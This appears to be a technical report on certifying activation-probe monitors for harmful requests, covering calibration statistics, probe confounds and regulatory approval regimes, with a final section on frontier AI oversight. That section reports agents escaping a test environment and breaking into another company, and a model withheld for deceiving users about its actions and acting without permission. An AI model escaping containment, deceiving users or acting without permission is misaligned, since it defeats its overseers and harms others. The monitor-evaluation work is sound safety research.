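299 cases are enough to certify a threshold, but it will usually be a poor one, because it has to be at least as high as the highest of 299 harmless scores, and many harmful requests score lower than that. The next table shows typical results for a probe with a separation of 3.17, which would detect 80% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. The calculations again assume that scores follow bell curves.

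| Harmless cases | Alarms allowed among them | Typical true false-alarm rate | Typical detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.23% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.69% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 78% |
| 30,000 | 271 | 0.91% | 79% |

To detect 80% of harmful requests with a threshold set on 299 harmless ones, the probe would typically need a separation of about 3.67. Most deployers can easily collect more harmless requests, so they have little excuse for using so few.

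*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the guarantee holds for any amount of training data. Even a badly trained probe therefore gets a valid threshold, but its detection rate will be low.

Labelling mistakes can also lower detection. If reviewers miss some harmful requests in the supposedly harmless set, those requests score high and push the threshold up. With 0.5% of the set mislabelled, a threshold that appears to give 1% false alarms really gives about 0.6%, and detection falls from 80% to 75%. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) gives a correction that lowers the threshold while still controlling the true false-alarm rate with high probability. A deployer with a few dozen alarms in its calibration set could also reread those requests.

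### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction is a related method that needs a slightly weaker assumption and gives a weaker guarantee. It assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new harmless request's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 3,001 scores. If the deployer sets the threshold at the 30th highest of the 3,000 calibration scores, the chance that the next harmless request scores above it is at most 30/3,001, or just under 1%.

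That 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the deployer might have drawn. Nearly half of those sets would give a threshold with a true rate above 1%, so a certificate that guarantees a rate below 1% with 95% confidence needs the stricter threshold at the 21st score. Gao points out that this stronger guarantee also requires the cases to be independent, not just exchangeable.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, applied conformal methods to linear probes that predict what a model will do, such as refuse a request, before it generates any text. The probe makes a prediction only when its confidence is high, and otherwise the model answers as usual. On a set of malicious and benign prompts, the probe made a prediction about refusal in 83% of cases, and over 90% of those predictions were correct. A probe for whether the model would be confident in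 its answer typically made a prediction in only about 4% of cases.

Ashok and May describe a provable guarantee that each prediction is right with at least the chosen probability. The theorem they cite is weaker, covering only the chance that a set of possible labels contains the right one, averaged over all cases, including those where the set is empty and the probe gives no verdict. Their experiments also use a different rule, which picks the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of validation predictions are correct. This rule has the same weakness as letting exactly 30 of 3,000 cases trigger alarms. In one task, predicting whether the model would produce correctly formatted output, accuracy fell as low as 84%.

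An average over all requests would be useless to the hypothetical deployer anyway. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that labels every request harmless is right 99.99% of the time. The deployer has to calibrate the monitor on harmless requests alone, as the rank method does, and test detection on harmful ones.

Exchangeability fails if the calibration requests come from a benchmark and the new ones from users, if traffic changes over the year, or if attackers adapt to the monitor. Ashok and May tested one such change by calibrating probes on every dataset except the one they tested. Letting confident probes replace the model's reasoning lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average. Accuracy had risen slightly in the main experiments, which covered more kinds of task. The loss is small, but no theorem limits how large it could be on another dataset.

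### Measuring detection and comparing it with the prediction

The certificate requires 97.5% confidence for each rate, which lowers the number of false alarms allowed on 10,000 harmless cases from 83 to 80. If the deployer tests detection on 2,000 fresh harmful requests, the probe may miss at most 364, a detection rate of at least 81.8%.

These margins make the test hard to pass. Under the bell-curve assumption, the probe trained on 10,000 labels detects 83% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only about 81% at a threshold that allows 80 false alarms in 10,000. Although this probe meets the requirement, it would pass only about one time in three. A deployer that wants to pass reliably has to aim for a probe that performs better than the certified level, and the advance prediction should be for the threshold the deployer will use.

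If the measured detection rate falls outside the predicted range, other measurements can help explain why. Suppose the probe detects 70% instead of the predicted 83%. If its AUROC is also below the predicted 0.990, the separation was probably smaller than the pilot indicated, or the fresh requests come from a different population. If the AUROC matches the prediction, the deployer should check the threshold and the tails of the scores.

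In two of Gao's tests, the AUROC looked good but detection fell short. The first used probes that recognise high-stakes conversations, on data from McKenzie and colleagues. The second used probes that predict whether a model will refuse a request. Gao set a pass mark of 80% detection at false-alarm limits of both 5% and 10%, and set the thresholds by the rank method with 95% confidence. The monitors in the table combine activations with text features.

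| Task | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | Detection at 5% budget (actual false alarms) | Detection at 10% budget (actual false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Future refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |

Both monitors missed the pass mark at both budgets. The failure at 5% was predictable from the AUROC alone, because 80% detection at 5% false alarms needs an AUROC of 0.961 under the bell-curve assumption. In the first task, the small calibration set lowered detection further. With 69 cases, only a threshold at the highest score qualifies for the 5% budget, so the monitor's false-alarm rate was less than a seventh of what was allowed. More harmless cases would probably have recovered some of the lost detection. In the second task, Gao found that even an uncertified threshold for the activation probe detected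 only 75% at 5% false alarms, so the main problem was overlap between the classes. Gao had already seen earlier results on both benchmarks, so these were not blind tests.

In a third setting, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, but even a 10% limit on the false alarm rate requires 29. No threshold qualified, so the monitor never raised an alarm. A report of "zero false alarms" would have been true, but it would not have shown that the monitor could tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

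Counting false alarms on fresh cases shows whether the calibration cases were representative. In the AgentDojo experiment described earlier, the rank method put the false-alarm rate below 8.9%, but 14 of 75 fresh harmless cases triggered alarms. Gao calculated that, even allowing for chance variation in the threshold, the probability of 14 or more alarms would be only 0.17% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. A deployer who sets the threshold at the 21st highest of 3,000 scores and then tests 3,000 fresh requests should expect about 21 alarms. A count of 40 or more would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tests, so the deployer should recheck its data if that happens.

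Gao also tried fitting a probe specifically for false-alarm rates up to 10%, the part of the curve that matters. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% false-alarm budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Doing the same for the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%, so the method isn't dependable. Still, the 10% result shows that the probe with the best AUROC can be the worse one to use as an alarm.

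### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose the probe passes with exactly 80% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate, and the deployer receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The probe catches 80 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 126 is real. In the earlier example, which had a thousand harmful requests per million, about one alarm in thirteen was real.

A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases shows none of this. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, score their probes on such balanced test sets, which is fine for their purpose because detection and false-alarm rates don't depend on the balance. But the share of alarms that are correct does depend on it. For the deployer's probe, that share would be 99% in a balanced test, compared with 0.8% in use.

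For half of the alarms to be real while the probe catches 80 of the 100 harmful cases, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.008%. This would require a separation of about 4.6, and showing that the probe meets that rate would take about 37,000 harmless cases with no alarms. At that false-alarm rate, the deployer's probe would detect only 27% of the harmful cases.

Adding a second monitor is usually easier. If a slower classifier keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, 72 real and 100 false alarms remain, which a few reviewers could read in a day. This assumes the classifier does as well on flagged requests as on others. It may do worse, because the harmless requests that the probe wrongly flags are probably hard for the classifier too.

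The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of harmless traffic. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts chosen because they sound harmful. That threshold was uncalibrated, but a calibrated one can have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose the deployer's threshold has an overall false-alarm rate of 1% but flags 10% of such prompts, which make up 1% of harmless traffic. If these prompts grow to 10% of harmless traffic, perhaps because a security company becomes a customer, the overall rate rises to 1.8% although the probe hasn't changed. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) makes a similar calculation for probes that look for planted instructions in an agent's tool results, estimating how many alarms someone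 would have to check as more of the normal results contain harmless instructions.

### What the probe is detecting

A probe can pass the test by responding to something that merely accompanies harm in the test data. Its measured rates are still correct for that kind of data, but further checks help the deployer judge whether those rates will hold when the wording or the users change.

**Text-only classifier.** The simplest classifier that uses only the text, and no activations, counts words and word pairs. Lee and Kondor found that one reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection. A probe that scores 0.95 on such data may have learned little more than a list of words common in harmful text. On XSTest, where alarming words occur in both harmful and harmless prompts, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer* scored 0.88 to 0.93 and the text classifier scored 0.73. On a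 second benchmark, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64, so most of the probes' lead disappeared for some models.

In Gao's high-stakes task, adding activations to the text features raised detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%. At the 10% budget, the gain was about eight points and could be due to chance.

Matched pairs make this check harder to pass. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) uses 70 pairs of similarly phrased requests on the same topic, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports that AUROCs on these pairs fell to between 0.59 and 0.69.

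A similar problem affects probes that should predict what a model is about to do. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi describe a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned model from its original version (AUROC 1.000), but its score did not cross the threshold in any of 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action. In another model, their probes identified the subject of a prompt almost perfectly, but the best predictor of behaviour was only five percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

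The deployer gives the model random weights, fits the same kind of probe to its activations, and repeats this with new random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test. If the deployer tries B sets of random weights, and r of the resulting probes do at least as well as the one fitted to the real model, the p-value is (1 + r)/(B + 1).

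Researchers probed BERT, an early language model, for whether film reviews were positive. Probes at every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 random networks. For grammatical categories, only probes on the middle layers did. With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, so a layer fails at the usual 5% level if even one of them matches or beats it. A deployer should use a hundred or more. If the real model still doesn't do significantly better, the probe is relying on the words passing through the network, and the deployer should expect it to be about as fragile as a classifier based on word counts.

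**Removing the probe's direction.** The deployer replaces each activation vector x with

x − (w·x/|w|²)w,

which sets its component along w to zero, and lets the model continue. If the model was using that component, its behaviour should change. For a refusal probe, for example, the model should refuse less often. If nothing changes, the probe may be reading a by-product that the model ignores. It may also be that the model has a second route to the same behaviour, a possibility that Méloux and colleagues discuss, so this outcome is hard to interpret. The hypothetical deployer doesn't need its probe to pass this check, because it promises to detect harmful requests and makes no claim about how the model handles them. A developer who claims to detect a model's intention to deceive does need it.

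**The model's own refusals.** Many models already refuse harmful requests, and a probe that flags only those adds little protection. To compare probes with refusals fairly, Mishra and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. They tested 15 open models on prompts reworded so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked suspicious. The table gives the median share of harmful prompts caught. The median matched false-alarm rate was 4.5%.

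| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, a published probe, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe with 2,000 examples per class, read at the end of the request | 31% |
| Word-count classifier with the same examples | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier with the same examples | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
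| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |

On ordinary test data, the activation probes had all reached an AUROC of at least 0.998, which gave no hint of these results.

Mishra and colleagues show that the probe in the last row, despite its apparent success, mostly reads the model's decision to refuse. They compared pairs of models on prompts that one refused and the other answered. Each model's probe score tended to follow its own decision just before the reply, but hardly did at the end of the request. The probe beats the refusals partly because the researchers counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. An outside audit examined 135 harmful prompts that this method had counted as answered and found that only 13 of the replies gave harmful help. The refusals therefore caught more than 32%, and the probe's real advantage is smaller.

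A probe that copies the model's decision to refuse can warn of a refusal early, but it can't be an independent check. Each of three models examined closely answered between 366 and 568 harmful prompts, framed as persuasive arguments, that went undetected by Latent Guard at both positions and by Llama Guard 3. The comparison is imprecise because about 24 flagged harmless prompts set the threshold for each model. The deployer should still run this comparison, because a probe that catches 80% of harmful requests may add very little if the model would have refused nearly all of them anyway.

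### Scoring a prediction method

One accurate prediction could be luck. To judge the method, someone has to apply it to many probes, record each prediction before the test, and keep the failed predictions in the record. The table scores two invented methods on five invented probes with measured detection rates of 62%, 71%, 78%, 84% and 90%.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 72%, 80%, 88%, 93%, 98% | 65%, 69%, 76%, 88%, 86% |
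| Order of the five probes | All correct | Last two swapped |
| Average size of the error | 9.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Probes predicted to reach 80% | 4 | 2 |
| Of these, probes that fell short | 2 | 0 |

Method A ranks the probes perfectly, so it would be the better choice for picking a layer. But it would be a poor basis for certificates, since half of the certificates based on it would be false. If earlier probes had averaged 77%, predicting 77% for every new probe would give an average error of 8.4 points, which is also lower than Method A's. A prediction method that can't beat this kind of guess isn't worth the effort.

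If the deployer attaches 90% ranges to its predictions, those should be scored too, and about nine in ten should contain the true rate. The measured rate is uncertain, with a standard error of 2.8 points for a probe that detects 80% of 200 harmful requests, so some ranges will miss it only because the test was small. The usual measure for forecasts of the chance of passing is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Overconfidence can lead to a much worse score, such as 0.81 for a forecast of 90% followed by a failure.

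Counting probes exaggerates the evidence when they share a model, a dataset or a fitting method. Mishra and colleagues compared 38 combinations of probe, position and training data, and found that those that followed the model's own decision more closely gained more over the refusals. For the 30 not designed to detect refusal, the rank correlation was 0.83. They give no p-value because the 38 combinations have so much in common. The correlation was only 0.43 among probes read at the end of the request and 0.63 among those read just before the reply, so much of the overall figure comes from the difference between the two positions. A fair test of a prediction method should hold out whole model families and datasets while its designers tune it, then score it on them.

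A regulator could also use the binomial rule to decide how many tested certificates to ask for. If 29 independent certificates all turn out to be true, the regulator can be 95% confident that the method issues false ones less than 10% of the time. For a limit of 5%, all of 59 independent certificates would have to be true. Certificates for 29 layers of one model would not count as independent, because a single wrong assumption about that model could make them all false.

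## How regulators already approve learning systems in advance

Developers of aircraft systems and medical devices also want to know, before they finish training a model, what a regulator will accept. The EU's aviation agency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU's AI Act differ in what a developer must settle before training, what evidence it needs, what it has to test afterwards and what ends the approval.

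### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment. In conventional development, engineers break a system's requirements down until each component has its own. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) points out that such requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learned from data.

In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up working on autonomous flight, published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, a report on what could replace such requirements. One candidate was a generalisation bound, a proven limit on how much worse a model can do in operation than in development. In later guidance, EASA concluded from the report that these bounds are often too loose for large models unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data.

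A second joint report followed in 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) later added an appendix on whether graphics processors can comply with aviation's hardware guidance.

The reports contributed to an EASA concept paper. In Issue 02, from March 2024, EASA sets objectives for machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it in a certification project, and applicants can use it to prepare until formal rules exist. The table pairs the paper's most relevant objectives with what the deployer of the 80% and 1% probe might supply.

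| Stage | EASA's objective | The deployer's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Record the model family, the learning algorithm and the expected performance | Logistic regression at layer 20, with a predicted detection rate of 83% |
| Before training | Provide generalisation bounds | A limit on how far the true error can exceed the measured one |
| After training | Measure performance on an independent test set and pass the result to the safety assessment | False alarms and misses on fresh requests |
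| After training | Verify the anticipated bounds on the test set | A comparison of the test result with the limit |
| After training | Test robustness, including with unfamiliar and adversarial inputs | Requests in other styles, and attempts to evade the probe |

The wording on generalisation is short: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error in operation. A bound limits this gap with confidence 1 − δ, and EASA's example is

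gap < √( (h ln(2n/h) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where h is again the VC dimension and n the number of training examples. This is a shortened form of Vapnik's bound. For the deployer's probe, at 95% confidence, it gives 0.81 with 10,000 examples and 0.16 with a million, so it doesn't help much more than the original did.

EASA knows about this weakness and, until sharper bounds are available, lets applicants calculate a bound during testing that doesn't depend on the model's complexity, though this requires a large test set in addition to the training data. An applicant can therefore satisfy the objective with a held-out test, even though the objective belongs to the stage before training and seems to require a prediction.

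The later objective, verifying the anticipated bounds on the test set, is therefore rather strange. A bound calculated from the test set can't fail a check against the same test set. A bound of 0.81 can't realistically fail either, because almost any test result is consistent with it. The check is informative only if the bound is tight enough to fail and the applicant calculated it without some of the test cases. The objective's wording requires neither. The protection for passengers here comes from the performance level that the applicant fixes beforehand, together with an independent test of the finished model.

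The deployer's prediction of 78% to 87% detection would suit such a check better, because a test could easily prove it wrong. It isn't a bound in EASA's sense, though, because it depends on an assumed shape for the activations.

EASA expected to refine these means of compliance with results from a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval, which, according to EASA's slides, included a task named "Generalization guarantee". Where guarantees are especially hard to obtain, as with models trained without labels, the concept paper for now limits its guidance to low assurance levels, meaning functions whose failure would do little harm. A deployer with a weak guarantee could likewise limit the probe's role, using its alarms to send requests to a reviewer but not to block them.

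EASA's concept paper requires the applicant to confirm that the system can't learn in operation, and EASA doesn't currently accept systems that do. A developer that compresses a trained model in a way that alters its behaviour must assess the effect as part of training and verification. If the model fails the final test, the developer may adjust the data or the training settings, but EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new one.

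EASA is developing formal rules for AI in aviation, and on 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes it as a generic framework, which a second proposal would extend to the individual branches of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was still moving towards those branch-specific requirements.

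EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. The 2024 wording on bounds comes from the latest issue that isn't a draft. EASA's paper for the September conference, which doesn't mention bounds, suggests a looser question for authorities to ask applicants: how they verify that a model performs well enough and has the required "generalisation and robustness properties".

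### Medical devices

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device after the FDA has authorised it normally has to submit a new application. This works poorly for software that improves with every new batch of data. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that a predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get certain changes authorised in its first application, before the changed versions of the software exist.

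The FDA published its final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Baumhardt notes in *Small Change* (2025) that the final guidance covers AI in general, whereas the draft covered only machine learning. The final guidance otherwise differs little from the draft.

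According to the Federal Register notice (2024), a plan should describe the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their impact. The method is called the modification protocol. For each modification, it has to cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update itself, as Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications* summarises. The evaluation includes acceptance criteria, and a version that fails them doesn't go into service.

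The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on modifications to learning software gives an example close to the deployer's problem. A hypothetical monitor for intensive-care patients raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without losing sensitivity. A new version that achieves this would fall within the plan. The manufacturer would have to go back to the FDA if it discovered that the retrained software could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wanted to sell it for that purpose.

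The next table sketches such a plan for the hypothetical deployer. It assumes up to four updates of the language model in a year.

| Part of the plan | What the deployer might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | After an update of the language model, refit the probe's weights and reset its threshold. The layer, the type of probe and the definition of harm stay the same. |
| Protocol: data | Test on 10,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful requests that the engineers fitting the probe have not seen. |
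| Protocol: retraining | Logistic regression on the stored labels, with the penalty chosen by cross-validation. |
| Protocol: performance evaluation | At most 75 false alarms and 355 misses, with one attempt per update. |
| Protocol: update | Release the model and the probe together, and return to the old pair if the number of alarms leaves a stated range. |
| Impact assessment | More false alarms would delay the reviewers, and more misses would let harmful requests through unseen. List the safeguards against each. |

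The limits on false alarms and misses are slightly stricter than those for a single certificate, which were 80 and 364, because each test gives an inadequate probe a small chance of passing and these chances add up over the year. To be 95% confident that no inadequate probe enters service, the deployer divides the permitted 5% chance of error among eight tests, two for each update.

Unlimited attempts would be far more damaging. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is just above 1% and the deployer uses the ordinary limit of 83 false alarms in 10,000. The probe then has about a 4.6% chance of passing each fresh test. If the deployer keeps making small, useless adjustments and retesting, the chance of at least one pass in twenty attempts is about 61%. Even excellent acceptance criteria therefore offer little protection unless the protocol also limits the number of attempts, or at least makes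 the deployer record the failures and allow for them.

EASA's warning about spoiled test sets applies here too. If the deployer uses what it learned from a failed test to refit the probe, the next test needs new requests. Harmless ones are easy to collect, but finding another 2,000 harmful ones could mean reading about two million requests. That work, more than the statistics, probably limits how often the deployer can update the model.

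A new version goes into service only if it meets the plan's acceptance criteria, so the plan need not forecast how well that version will perform. The impact assessment is a forecast of sorts, but it concerns the benefits and risks of a change. A manufacturer that is too optimistic about retraining wastes money on versions that fail, while patients continue to use the old one. Forecasting performance still matters commercially, because if no version can meet the criteria, the manufacturer cannot release any update under the plan.

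The manufacturer has to return to the FDA for a significant change that the plan doesn't describe or that is made without following the protocol. Mondaq reports that the FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss early on whether the planned changes are suitable. This is sensible because an overly broad description would authorise changes that the protocol's tests can't evaluate.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

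The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen applicants for jobs or loans. A provider must carry out a conformity assessment before putting such a system on the market. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider makes this assessment itself, so no outside body approves the system in advance.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, Article 43(4) does not count changes to the system "and its performance" as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

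If a deployer refits a frozen probe every few months, it probably doesn't matter much whether its system "continues to learn" in this sense, because the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes for every kind of system. Article 43(4) explains what planning means for systems that keep learning.

Because it mentions performance, the Act comes closer than the FDA's guidance to requiring a predicted result, but the article doesn't specify how precise the prediction has to be. If a provider wrote that the next version would detect exactly 83% of harmful requests, a version that detected 90% would, on a literal reading, be an unplanned change. It makes more sense for the provider to promise to meet thresholds, such as "at least 80% detection and at most 1% false alarms". Article 9 similarly requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds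 defined beforehand.

No provider has had to rely on these rules yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. It is still unknown how much detail an assessor will expect in a description of planned changes.

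The Act reaches aviation only indirectly. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains the requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The rule on planned changes is in Section 5, so an aircraft manufacturer can't assume that a change it planned in advance will be exempt from a new EASA review.

### A procedure and a pass mark

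| | EASA's 2024 guidance | FDA change control plan | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer fixes before training | Learning method, expected performance and a generalisation bound | Permitted changes, methods and acceptance criteria | Planned changes, their effect on performance and test thresholds |
| Who reviews it | EASA | FDA | Usually the provider itself |
| What happens after training | An independent test, then EASA's decision | The manufacturer runs the tests in its protocol | The provider tests against its thresholds |
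| What falls outside the approval | Learning in operation | A significant change outside the plan | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose |

All three regimes depend on a procedure and a pass mark. EASA comes closest to using a prediction as evidence, but it accepts a bound from the test phase instead and still tests the finished model. The FDA authorises a future version only on condition that it passes. Under the AI Act, a provider can decide in advance what will change and by how much, but must still test the system. A deployer who offered a predicted detection rate of 83% in place of a measurement would not satisfy any of them.

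This helps anyone who wants to certify probes, because a procedure is much easier to promise than a result. The change control plan would work for probes almost unchanged, if someone other than the deployer reviews it. EASA's idea of an operational design domain, the range of conditions for which a system is designed, is also useful. For example, the deployer's earlier certificate covers only requests in English. The deployer can enforce that limit by detecting the language of each request and sending all others to a slower classifier.

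The main difficulty is that these regimes regulate changes to the learning system itself, but a probe can fail because something else changes. A frozen probe doesn't learn in operation, so by itself it would meet EASA's condition. But Shire and Kim found that updating the model can raise the probe's false-alarm rate 17-fold. Approval therefore has to cover the probe and the model together, and an update to either has to count as a modification of both.

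A medical device manufacturer usually controls the software it plans to retrain, so it can describe the changes in advance. A deployer that rents its model can do so only if its supplier describes the next update in useful detail. The number of training steps isn't enough, because the choice of training data also matters a great deal. Without a useful description, the plan has to treat every update as potentially harmful and require the full set of tests.

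A model that updates its own weights every day would be harder still, and EASA would reject it under the current guidance. Article 43(4) of the AI Act is written for systems of this kind, but permission to change isn't evidence that the probe still works. The deployer in the example would need to test the new pair every day, and it has too few harmful requests for that. It could instead certify the probe for a range of changes, but only if it could show that the daily updates stay within that range.

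Another difference is that people who want harmful answers change their requests when a probe blocks them. EASA's guidance includes adversarial test cases, but its examples of adverse conditions for a camera system are snow and fog, which don't adapt to the camera. With a probe, the pass mark in a change control plan would end up applying to last year's attacks, even if the deployer had followed the protocol exactly. The plan can reduce this problem by requiring recent attacks in every test set and by having the approval expire on a set date even if the model stays the same.

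Finally, the deployer sees only part of what goes wrong in use. EASA's conference paper suggests asking applicants how they will detect falling performance and shifts in the data after deployment. False alarms are easy to track because reviewers see every alarm, but misses are much harder to find. On the earlier figures, about 989,000 requests a day go unflagged, and 200 of them are harmful. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged requests at random would expect to find two misses. If detection had fallen to 60%, they would expect four, and one sample of that size isn't enough to tell the two cases apart reliably. To notice such a drop, they would have to read far more unflagged traffic or regularly run the probe on requests already known to be harmful.

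## Using a certificate in the oversight of frontier AI

No regulator certifies frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) the way EASA certifies aircraft equipment. Developers make most of the important decisions themselves, and outsiders see only part of the evidence. How much an advance certificate would help depends on whether the decision is to start a training run, release a model, rely on a monitor in place of another safeguard, or accept a supplier's claim.

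### Starting a training run

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next month, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), those safeguards include activation classifiers that check every token the model generates. If an alert suggests a critical security violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

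OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to development as well as deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

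OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. They recommend live monitoring with a high detection rate (recall) and an alert that can pause a run automatically. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by Bu (卜), adds that the pause takes effect if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

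An advance certificate could make a vague claim of "high recall" checkable by specifying the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and which actions count before the training run. For example, it could state that a probe refitted at every checkpoint will detect at least 80% of a defined set of forbidden actions with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, and that training will pause if measured detection falls below 75%.

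A rule like this needs a large test set. Suppose the true detection rate stays at 80% and the developer tests the probe on 200 fresh cases at each of 20 checkpoints. There is about an even chance that at least one result will fall below 75% and pause the run needlessly. With 2,000 cases per checkpoint, this would almost never happen. Real examples of forbidden actions are rare, so most of the cases would have to be staged, and the certificate would depend on staged misbehaviour producing activations similar to those of real misbehaviour.

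The predicted 80% would be a forecast from smaller runs or earlier checkpoints, and it could be badly wrong if the readable signal fades during training, as it did in one of Carmichael's Pythia models. The pause rule therefore protects people more than the forecast does. The forecast still helps the developer, who can build another safeguard before paying for a run that would probably stop halfway.

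Colleagues would be the first to check the certificate. Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to Bu, another staff member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond, and then the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. The commentator TheZvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that veto power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

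OpenAI also decides which runs need a safety case. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman concerned about artificial intelligence taking control over humans* quotes Altman as saying that the company now writes one before frontier runs it expects to increase capability significantly. A run that increases capability more than expected could therefore begin without one.

### Releasing a model

By the time a model is considered for release, the developer can fit and test the probe and use the measured detection rate instead of the predicted one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment, with evaluations of monitorability during training and before deployment. An advance certificate would fix the pass marks for these reviews and show the reviewers what the developer had expected.

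OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows how a forecast differs from a test. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report described by TheZvi, tests of the finished model found that it deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did, and that it carried out tasks without asking permission. A forecast could not have replaced those tests, but a recorded one would show whether the regression had surprised the developer. A developer who was surprised has less reason to trust its forecast for the next run.

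Four outside organisations may soon be able to check such records at OpenAI. TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, they can get model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. It will assess four claims, including that reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. This is close to what a certificate for a monitor would state. TheZvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

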